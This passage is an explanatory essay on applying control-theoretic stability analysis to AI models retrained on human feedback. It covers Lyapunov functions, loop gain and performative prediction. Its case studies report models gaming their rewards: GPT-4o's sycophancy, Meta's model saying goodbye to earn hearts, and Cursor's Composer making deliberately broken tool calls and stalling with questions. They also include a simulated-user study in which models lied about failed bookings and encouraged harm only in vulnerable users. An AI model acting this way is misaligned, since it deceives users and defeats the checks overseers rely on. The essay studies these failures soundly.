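# Can control-theoretic stability analysis give guarantees for AI models continually retrained on human feedback?

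## What is the loop, and what would a stability guarantee say about it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mostly language models, on people's judgements of the models' outputs. It became famous with ChatGPT, and developers still use it as one of several training stages. Lambert (2025) says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this stage deals with style and with preferences too subtle to put into numbers.

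Developers seldom train a model on human feedback only once. In a retraining loop, they release a model, collect people's reactions to it, train the next version on those reactions, and release that version. Engineers have long used control theory to study systems in which the result of each round feeds into the next, and they have proved that certain loops settle down instead of drifting off or swinging back and forth. Whether such a proof can cover a retraining loop depends on what passes from one round to the next and on how "settle down" is defined.

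### One round of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and OpenAI later used nearly the same methods to train ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3, which had only learnt to continue text, to imitate them. The developers then sampled between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine answers give 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the data already contain a good deal of noise.

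To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the gap between two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores, usually a language model that outputs one number. It is trained to minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the comparisons.

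This formula uses only the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so the InstructGPT developers had to set the zero point manually, by shifting the scores until the contractors' own examples averaged 0. This matters for monitoring a loop, because raw scores can change a lot from one round to the next while the preferences they encode stay the same.

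The last step trains the policy, meaning the language model itself, seen as a rule π that gives each possible answer a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − κ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those answers. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model π_ref, typically the fine-tuned model from the start of the process, and it grows as the policy favours answers to which the reference gave little probability. The weight κ sets the price of moving away. The usual optimiser is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which samples answers, scores them and changes the model's parameters in small steps.

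For a fixed reward model, this objective has an exact solution in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ). *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this solution. Because the reward is divided by κ, a smaller κ makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the reward model. The experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used κ = 0.0001. At the exact optimum for that κ, overrating one answer by just 0.001 points relative to another would multiply the odds of the overrated answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A real run (6,000 PPO steps in their case) may stop far from the optimum, so the length of training also limits the damage.

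### Closing the loop

Training pushes the policy towards answers unlike those the contractors compared, where the reward model has little data to support its scores. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a lack of data in that range. To fill that gap, roughly once a week they had crowdworkers compare answers from their newest models, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. Because RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike, they also deployed several versions at once to keep some variety in the data.

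Meta did something similar with Llama 2. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. Fixed material like this, whether old data or an old model, is an anchor that constrains every round and that the loop cannot change.

Wolf and colleagues write the whole procedure as an algorithm that repeats in rounds. In each round, developers sample pairs of answers from the previous policy, label them, optionally merge the labels with earlier ones, fit a reward model, optionally average it with its predecessors, choose a starting point for the new policy, and train it. These options determine what one round passes on to the next. If developers use only the newest comparisons and restart the policy from the original fine-tuned model each time, only the latest policy carries over. If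 they pool all the comparisons instead, those carry over too, and a batch of bad labels from round one still affects round four, though diluted by newer labels.

### Three loops at three speeds

In control theory, the state of a system is whatever one needs to know now to work out its next step. RLHF has no single state because it contains three nested loops.

The fastest loop is the gradient loop, which operates within one training run. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, the optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters, and the adjusted policy produces new answers, all within seconds or minutes. The state is the policy's parameters and any running averages the optimiser keeps. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) treats the PPO update as a feedback loop with three signals: the reward, the KL divergence, and the ratio between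 an answer's probability under the new and the old policy. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) calls the language model the "plant", the engineer's word for the thing under control, and treats the reward model as the source of the feedback signal. Proofs exist at this level, such as the one in *EntroPIC* (2025) for a controller that steers the randomness of a model's answers during training. But the reward model stays frozen throughout, and no human gives feedback during the run.

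The next loop is the reward-model loop, which takes days or weeks and alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. Its state consists of both models' parameters and any archive of comparisons the developers keep. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses the pair as a coupled dynamical system, since the policy generates the reward model's training data and the reward model supplies the policy's training target. The analysis treats human raters only as a measuring instrument and assumes that what they want stays the same.

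The slowest loop is the retraining loop itself, between the deployed model and the people who use it. Its state has to include what those people currently ask for, expect and approve of. Standard RLHF doesn't represent any of this. As Lambert explains, each prompt comes from a stored dataset and the model's answer has no effect on the next prompt, so one prompt and one answer make a complete episode. Although this is a fair description of a dataset, it is a poor description of a product whose users return with habits that the product has helped to form.

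When loops run at different speeds, a standard engineering shortcut is to treat the fast loop as already settled and the slow one as frozen. Gauthier and colleagues use it to replace the reward model with its best response to the current policy, which is reasonable if the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates. The shortcut also requires a single best response. They ensure this by assuming that the reward model's loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which does not hold in general for large neural networks. Even where the shortcut works, stability in the fast loop does not guarantee stability in the slow one, because every training run can converge perfectly while the sequence of finished models swings ever more widely.

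### Equilibria and Lyapunov functions

The equation x(t+1) = f(x(t)) describes one round of a loop, where x is the state and t counts rounds. An equilibrium, or fixed point, is a state x* that a round leaves unchanged, so f(x*) = x*. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) collects the standard definitions. An equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if, for any chosen tolerance, the state always stays within that tolerance of x* when it starts close enough to x*. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, the state converges to x* when it starts close enough. A ball on a flat table is stable but not asymptotically stable, because it stays wherever someone nudges it. A ball at the bottom of a bowl with a little friction is asymptotically stable.

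The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to check these conditions without following every possible path, which would be impractical. His method uses a function V, similar to height in the bowl, that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never larger after a round than before it. If such a V exists, the equilibrium is stable. If V also strictly falls at every other state, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. This holds from every starting point if V also grows without limit as the state moves away from the equilibrium.

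The simplest loop has one number in it:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b.

Let x(t) be the average length, in hundreds of words, of the answers given by version t of a model. Suppose the next version's average length is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b, where b is a constant and a describes how the length in one version affects the length in the next through people's ratings. If a is not 1, the equilibrium length is x* = b/(1 − a), and the deviation from it, d(t) = x(t) − x*, obeys d(t+1) = a·d(t). The squared deviation, V(t) = d(t)², then obeys V(t+1) = a²·V(t), so the length converges to the equilibrium from every starting point only if a lies between −1 and 1.

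With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the equilibrium is 2, or 200 words. A model that starts at 1,000 words goes to 600, 400, 300 and then 250. V falls to a quarter of its previous value each round, from 64 to 16, 4, 1 and 0.25.

Now take a = −1.2 and b = 4.4. The equilibrium is again 200 words, but people overreact. When answers are too long, their ratings favour short ones so strongly that the next version's answers are too short. Starting from 300 words, the average length goes to 80, 344, 27 and then 407 words, and V grows by 44% each round. The formula then gives −49 words, which is impossible, so it no longer describes the loop. A real loop would hit some limit at that point and might bounce between extremes indefinitely.

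Real states have billions of numbers instead of one, so a becomes a matrix A. Bof and colleagues state that a linear system returns to equilibrium from any starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain directions, are smaller than 1 in absolute value. For a nonlinear system, the same test applied to the slope of f at the equilibrium determines how the system behaves nearby.

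### Contraction, loop gain and region of attraction

A Lyapunov function of this kind measures progress towards a particular equilibrium. Nobody knows beforehand what model a retraining loop would settle on, or whether there is one, so many of the useful proofs go another way. They show that a round is a contraction: it brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ρ · ‖x − y‖, with ρ < 1.

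After t rounds, the gap between two histories is at most ρ^t times its initial size. If every round keeps the state inside the region where the inequality holds, that region contains exactly one equilibrium, and the loop converges to it from any starting point there. In the one-number loop, ρ is the absolute value of a.

The factor ρ is the loop gain, the most by which one trip around the loop can multiply a deviation. Multiplying the maximum gains of the individual steps gives an upper bound on ρ. If a one-unit change in the reward model moves the policy by at most 3 units, a one-unit change in the policy moves people's ratings by at most 0.5, and a one-unit change in ratings moves the next reward model by at most 0.4, then the loop gain is at most 0.6. So the loop can be stable even if the policy reacts strongly, as long as another step responds weakly enough. A bound above 1 is inconclusive,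 because it describes the worst case and the loop may still converge. Performative prediction, the theory of learning when a deployed model changes its own future data, gives a formula for ρ in simple cases.

Many loops have more than one equilibrium, so the outcome depends on the starting point. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) defines an equilibrium's region of attraction as the set of initial states from which the system converges to it. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out a small example in full. It involves no human feedback, but the policy does select its own training data. An agent chooses between two options, S and E, and keeps refitting an internal code to the data its choices produce. The code must represent three features in two dimensions, so it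 represents the frequent option well at the expense of the rare one. In the main example, an agent that always picks S earns 0 and would get −0.5 from a single try at E, although it could earn 0.5 from E after refitting. Always picking S and always picking E are both asymptotically stable. An unstable equilibrium separates their regions of attraction, at a probability of choosing E somewhere between 0.38 and 0.62. A correct proof that S is stable would therefore be of little use to someone who wanted the agent to learn the better option, E.

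### Two other meanings of "stability"

Papers on RLHF and related methods use "stability" in at least two other senses, and readers can easily mistake a guarantee in one of those senses for a guarantee about the loop.

Numerical stability concerns whether a single training run collapses. To save time, developers usually generate answers with one piece of software and compute the updates with another. Because rounding depends on the order of operations, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) traces this mismatch mainly to BF16, a number format with a wide range and few digits of precision, and nearly removes it by switching to the more precise FP16. Low precision may not be the only cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch changes during training and shrinks when the updates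 do, so repeatedly halving the learning rate limits it. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) cites experiments in which numerical disagreement alone made training collapse. These problems all belong to the gradient loop, so a developer can fix them completely and still have an unstable retraining loop, such as one with a gain of 1.2.

Algorithmic stability is a statistical idea about learning from limited data. An algorithm is uniformly stable if training on any two datasets that differ in one example produces policies that score almost the same on every prompt. Its performance on the training prompts is then a good guide to its performance on new ones. Li and colleagues use this idea to bound how far a trained policy falls short of the best one, and the bound shrinks roughly like 1/√n for n training prompts. They assume a linear reward model and training prompts that come to cover the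 relevant features as n grows.

That result assumes the data is sampled from a fixed source and doesn't model repeated rounds of training. In a retraining loop, the policy changes the source. The two ideas are related, because loop gain also depends on how sensitive training is to its data. But swapping one example in n is a much smaller disturbance than a change in what everybody writes.

### What a guarantee has to specify

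The claim that the loop is stable can be checked only if it specifies which quantity stays bounded, from which starting points, and under which disturbances.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) shows why a stability guarantee must specify which quantity is stable. It studies a language model that trains repeatedly on its own ratings of its own answers. The paper uses a contraction argument to prove that a number it calls the policy condition number stays bounded if the learning-rate parameter is small enough, and that the influence of the starting model dies out exponentially fast. This is a stability theorem, but it is about that number and the loop includes no people, so we can't use it to determine whether people would like the answers.

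The KL penalty yields another guarantee. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between 0 and R, and every round uses the same reference model. The reference model incurs no penalty, so it scores at least 0 on the objective. The optimal policy must do at least as well, which is possible only if κ · KL ≤ R. Hence the average divergence from the reference never exceeds R/κ. This bound holds in every round, from any starting point, whatever the ratings. But with R = 1 and κ = 0.0001, the limit is 10,000, which rules out very little. The guarantee also depends on keeping the reference model fixed. Gauthier and colleagues note that practical algorithms may measure the divergence from the previous round's policy instead, in which case the bound limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total.

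Local stability results tend to be vague about which starting points they cover. The eigenvalue test proves that some neighbourhood of an equilibrium is safe, but not how large that neighbourhood is. A Lyapunov function V can identify a specific set of safe starting points, because any bounded set of the form "V at most c" is safe if it lies wholly within the region where V strictly falls. We can then ask whether the model now in service is in that set.

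A retraining loop is always subject to disturbances. Raters disagree, contractors leave, a new product brings in new users, and the developers switch to a bigger base model. In a contracting loop, the effect of a single shock dies out, but if shocks keep coming, the loop settles only to within a band. In the one-number example, if something shifts the average length by up to w words every round, the deviation ends up no larger than w/(1 − |a|). Loops with a = 0.5 and a = 0.95 are both asymptotically stable by the textbook definition, but for w = 20 the bound is 40 words in the first and 400 in the second.

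## What has happened to models trained on their own users' feedback?

OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Cursor have each described training a model on its users' reactions. OpenAI and Meta give details of only one round of feedback and retraining, while Cursor repeated the process several times a day. All three companies intervened when they saw problems, so the evidence about what happens without intervention comes from simulated users.

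### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and within days had to go back to an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates in about a year, or one every two to three months on average. For each update, the developers trained the model against several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. When the signals conflict, their relative weights determine which behaviour the training favours.

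For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

For example, with invented numbers, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the primary and thumbs signals have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall (−0.8 + 0.4). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher (−0.6 + 0.8). Changing the signal weights alone therefore makes training favor the flattering answer.

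OpenAI's offline tests of the new version generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which compared the behaviour of a small number of users who received the new model with that of other users. The New York Times later reported that staff called the winning candidate HH (the article also ran in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

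Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers objected. OpenAI wrote that some of them thought the model felt "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of the Times report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to its metrics than to these doubts.

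The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, so the test was likely to give a good result whether or not the answers had improved. A test can expose a fault in the reward only if it measures something the reward leaves out. The testers' impressions provided such a measure, but OpenAI had no formal pre-release test for sycophancy.

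The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users helped alert OpenAI to the problem. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes a passage of the Times report saying that the A/B testers had liked HH but OpenAI's most vocal users did not.

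OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. But OpenAI still tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and according to the Times, HH had done well on that measure. The problem has outlasted the rollback. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was still working to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

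A rollback restores the model's parameters but doesn't reverse the model's effects on its users. OpenAI had already reversed one attempt to remove GPT-4o when it announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, but Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among them, partly because they found its successor cold. Their attachment to the model had become part of the state of the slowest loop, and it influenced what the company could do next.

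### Meta's heart reactions

OpenAI published no figures for how much weight it gave to users' clicks, but Meta did, in an experiment that varied only the weight. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot, which only about 0.1% of answers receive. They chose hearts because people who gave them more often on their first day were somewhat more likely to be still using the chatbot in the second week. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of answers with hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up clicks. This is a correlation, and it may arise because cheerful people are more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

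The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict the chance that an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model for one or two days each, with a KL penalty to keep them near the starting model. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

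Before this, the developers had checked the heart predictor against ten earlier models. Its average score for each model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that the model received in live tests. That correlation is high, but the developers had not optimised any of the ten for hearts. A predictor can rank such models well and still be easy to exploit once a model is trained against it.

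In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%), and the aggressive version received 28% more. Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, so tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts and quadrupled the loss in helpfulness.

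The extra hearts came mostly from a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some came from saying goodbye more often. People tend to send a heart as they finish a conversation, so in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The share of answers with "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two versions trained on hearts, which also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

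Han and colleagues found this by reading conversations. They judged the moderate version free of visible gaming, although it said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. Their remedy was to keep the weight on hearts low, and they suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

The experiment covers one round, from hearts to reward model to new policy to new hearts. Whether a second round would have made the goodbyes more frequent depends on how people react to a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye. If they still send hearts, the next reward model will again score goodbyes highly, but if they get annoyed, its training data will include evidence against goodbyes.

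### Cursor's fast loops

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the product Grok Build. Cursor's accounts are the most useful to a control engineer because they describe many rounds of training in quick succession.

The first loop trained Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

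0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor's training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own suggestions. After each update, the existing data came from the previous model, so Cursor had to release the new version to users and collect new data before updating it again. This took 1.5 to 2 hours, at a time when Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of coding, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mostly stopped showing suggestions that people didn't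 want.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a similar loop at Cursor for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor wanted to learn from real programmers because they are much harder to simulate than computers. In each round, it collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from people's work with the current version, turned their responses into rewards, and updated the model. It released the new version after testing that it had not become noticeably worse. Each round took about five hours. In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error, so changes this small are hard to interpret.

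Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward during training. It calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken tool calls, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, it began to produce broken calls deliberately. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

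In the other exploit, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, not explained in the post, the incentive to ask more of them never reversed. Editing rates fell steeply until staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

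Tab's reward avoids this flaw because showing nothing scores higher than a bad suggestion but lower than a good one. A model that stays silent too often loses reward, so training pushes it back toward making suggestions, as the side of a bowl pushes a ball back toward the bottom. Composer's reward had nothing to push the model back when it made fewer edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating, because they are trying to get work done and will react when it fails them. In their view, each exploit then becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for programmers, who can often see that an edit is missing or wrong. But although users' reactions fed into the reward every few hours, their dissatisfaction alone did not stop the fall in editing, and Cursor's staff had to look at the editing rate separately.

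It's unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training on synthetic tasks and written hints, and doesn't mention real-time training on users' responses. Human feedback still reaches the models, but more slowly. Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, said in a mid-2026 talk that the company uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to design evaluations and harder training problems (summarised in *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson, 2026). In July, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of programmers working with AI agents. So new models still learn from people's work with older ones, even if a round now takes months.

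### Simulated users and a loop without correction

The companies had commercial and ethical reasons not to leave a harmful loop running. Before any of these accounts appeared, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had run such a loop with language models playing the users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, the current model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained the next model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, using them as thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

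The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the model learnt to say the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist to people who wanted approval for things like drug use or violence, and it learnt to encourage them.

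Most people would not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of the users vulnerable in this way. The model learnt to recognise them from cues in the text and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently raises the average rating. Suppose vulnerable users rate harmful answers +1 and good ones −1, and other users do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice then earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while giving each group the answers it prefers earns 1. Training therefore favours telling the groups apart, but anyone watching average ratings would see a rise of only 0.04.

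The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety data into every round as an anchor. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training examples. The added data did improve the models' scores on public safety benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores might have thought the problem was solved. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model replaced its lies with attempts to talk users out of booking at all, which were harder to detect.

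The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. The authors cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained by RLHF misled real human raters about factual and coding questions. The later evidence from Meta's users is milder. The gains in hearts were largest in emotional conversations, where one would expect to find vulnerable people, but Han and colleagues didn't test whether the model treated vulnerable people differently. GPT-4o's sycophancy seems to have been widespread enough for many people to notice within days, whereas a model that flattered only one user in fifty would probably have taken longer to catch.

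### Runaway growth and convergence to a bad state

A loop can go wrong by running away, with each round pushing the model further in the same direction until it reaches some limit. It can also converge to a bad state, with the changes getting smaller until the model settles where people are worse off. Telling these apart requires at least two successive changes made under the same rules, and OpenAI and Meta each report only one.

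Composer's falling editing rate is the clearest case of runaway growth, because the incentive to edit less never reversed. But a rate can't fall below zero, so without intervention the loop might have ended with a coding assistant that asked questions and edited nothing. Mathematically, that would have been a stable equilibrium. The broken tool calls look more like convergence to a bad state. They were advantageous only on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, so the behavior would probably have stopped spreading once it covered those tasks.

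Training on feedback from simulated users gives the best example of convergence to a bad state. Ratings rose and levelled off while the model lied about bookings or encouraged drug use. The model may still have been changing when the ratings levelled off, but a developer would normally stop training and release it at that point.

It is harder to predict where GPT-4o would have ended up. OpenAI changed where the loop was heading by changing the weights, and the first step made the model more flattering. Complaints from users might have pushed later versions back, or approval from people who enjoyed the flattery might have outweighed the complaints. I can't tell which from my invented weights, and OpenAI rolled the model back after one step. In Meta's test, "bye" became more common by 1.3 percentage points at a weight of 0.1 and by 2.1 points at 0.3, which suggests that the effect levels off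 somewhat as the weight rises. But that compares weights, and further rounds of training could behave differently.

Cursor's loop kept working for many rounds partly because its engineers changed the reward when they found a fault. In the notation x(t+1) = f(x(t)), each change to the reward replaces f with a different function. A stability proof for the old f then no longer applies, and a proof for the new f has to start from the model the old loop produced.

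## When does repeated retraining settle down?

If a developer keeps the reward and the training method fixed, every round applies the same f. Whether the loop settles then depends on how much people's responses change when the model changes, and how much the next model changes when those responses change. In the theory of performative prediction, each of these sensitivities is a number, and retraining provably converges if their product is below 1. The proof relies on assumptions that language models violate.

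### Models that change their own data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call predictions performative when they influence their own targets, as in this example. They represent a model by its parameters θ and people's reaction to it by a distribution map D. Once the developer deploys θ, new data come from the distribution D(θ). For a chatbot, one item of data z might be a prompt, two answers and a user's choice between them. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits that item.

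In repeated risk minimisation, the developer deploys a model, collects the data it gives rise to, and replaces it with the model that fits those data best:

θ(t+1) = G(θ(t)), where G(θ) is the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over z drawn from D(θ).

A model θ* is performatively stable if G(θ*) = θ*, meaning that retraining on the data it helped produce returns the same model. This makes θ* a fixed point, but not necessarily a stable one in Lyapunov's sense, because retraining may move nearby models away from it. θ* also need not be the best model available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey *Performative Prediction* compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model helps produce never give a reason to change it.

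The map D depends only on the deployed model, so the theory assumes that deploying the same model twice, years apart, produces the same data both times. This leaves out the effects of users' history with earlier models, such as the attachment some users formed to GPT-4o. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brown and colleagues have extended the theory to data that also depend on the previous round's data. Retraining then converges to a fixed pair of model and population, provided that the data depend weakly enough on both the deployed model and the previous data.

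### Why retraining contracts

The theorem needs three constants. Sensitivity, L, limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ L · ‖θ − θ′‖.

W is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W is the least average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. If changing θ by 1 shifts every data point by 0.3, L is 0.3.

Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in one data point can change its pull on the model. The pull is the gradient ∇ℓ, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change:

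‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β · ‖z − z′‖.

Strong convexity, γ, requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ:

ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ) · (θ′ − θ) + (γ/2) · ‖θ′ − θ‖².

Such a loss has exactly one lowest point, and at a distance d from that point the gradient is at least γ · d.

Now take any two models, θ and φ, and retrain from each. Their datasets differ by at most L · ‖θ − φ‖. Since G(φ) is the best fit to φ's data, the pulls of those data on G(φ) cancel out. Swap in θ's data, and by smoothness the net pull on G(φ) becomes at most β · L · ‖θ − φ‖. But θ's data have their lowest loss at G(θ), so by strong convexity the same net pull is at least γ · ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖. Putting the two bounds together gives

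‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ · ‖θ − φ‖, with ρ = Lβ/γ.

This argument slightly simplifies the one in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey by ignoring best fits on the edge of the allowed range. If ρ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so it converges to the same performatively stable model from every starting model, and no other stable model exists. The distance V(θ) = ‖θ − θ*‖ is then a Lyapunov function, because each round multiplies it by at most ρ. Computing V requires knowing θ*, but a developer can compute the change from one version to the next, which is also multiplied by at most ρ each round.

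The loop gain ρ is the product of L, the gain from model to data, and β/γ, the gain from data to model. Control engineers call the requirement that ρ be below 1 the small-gain condition. With L = 0.3, β = 2 and γ = 1, training at most doubles any change in the data, and people's reactions to a change in the model change the data by at most 0.3 times as much. So ρ = 0.6, and after ten rounds at most 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of the initial error remains.

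Ten rounds take two years at OpenAI's pace of about five major updates a year, but only about two days with Cursor's five-hour rounds. With ρ = 0.95, cutting the error to 1% of its starting value can take 90 rounds, or 18 years at the first pace and 19 days at the second. Users, staff and base models would all change well within 18 years, so a gain just under 1 guarantees little for a slow loop. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem in which the error shrinks no faster than ρ^t, so convergence can be as slow as the bound allows.

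### What happens without the assumptions

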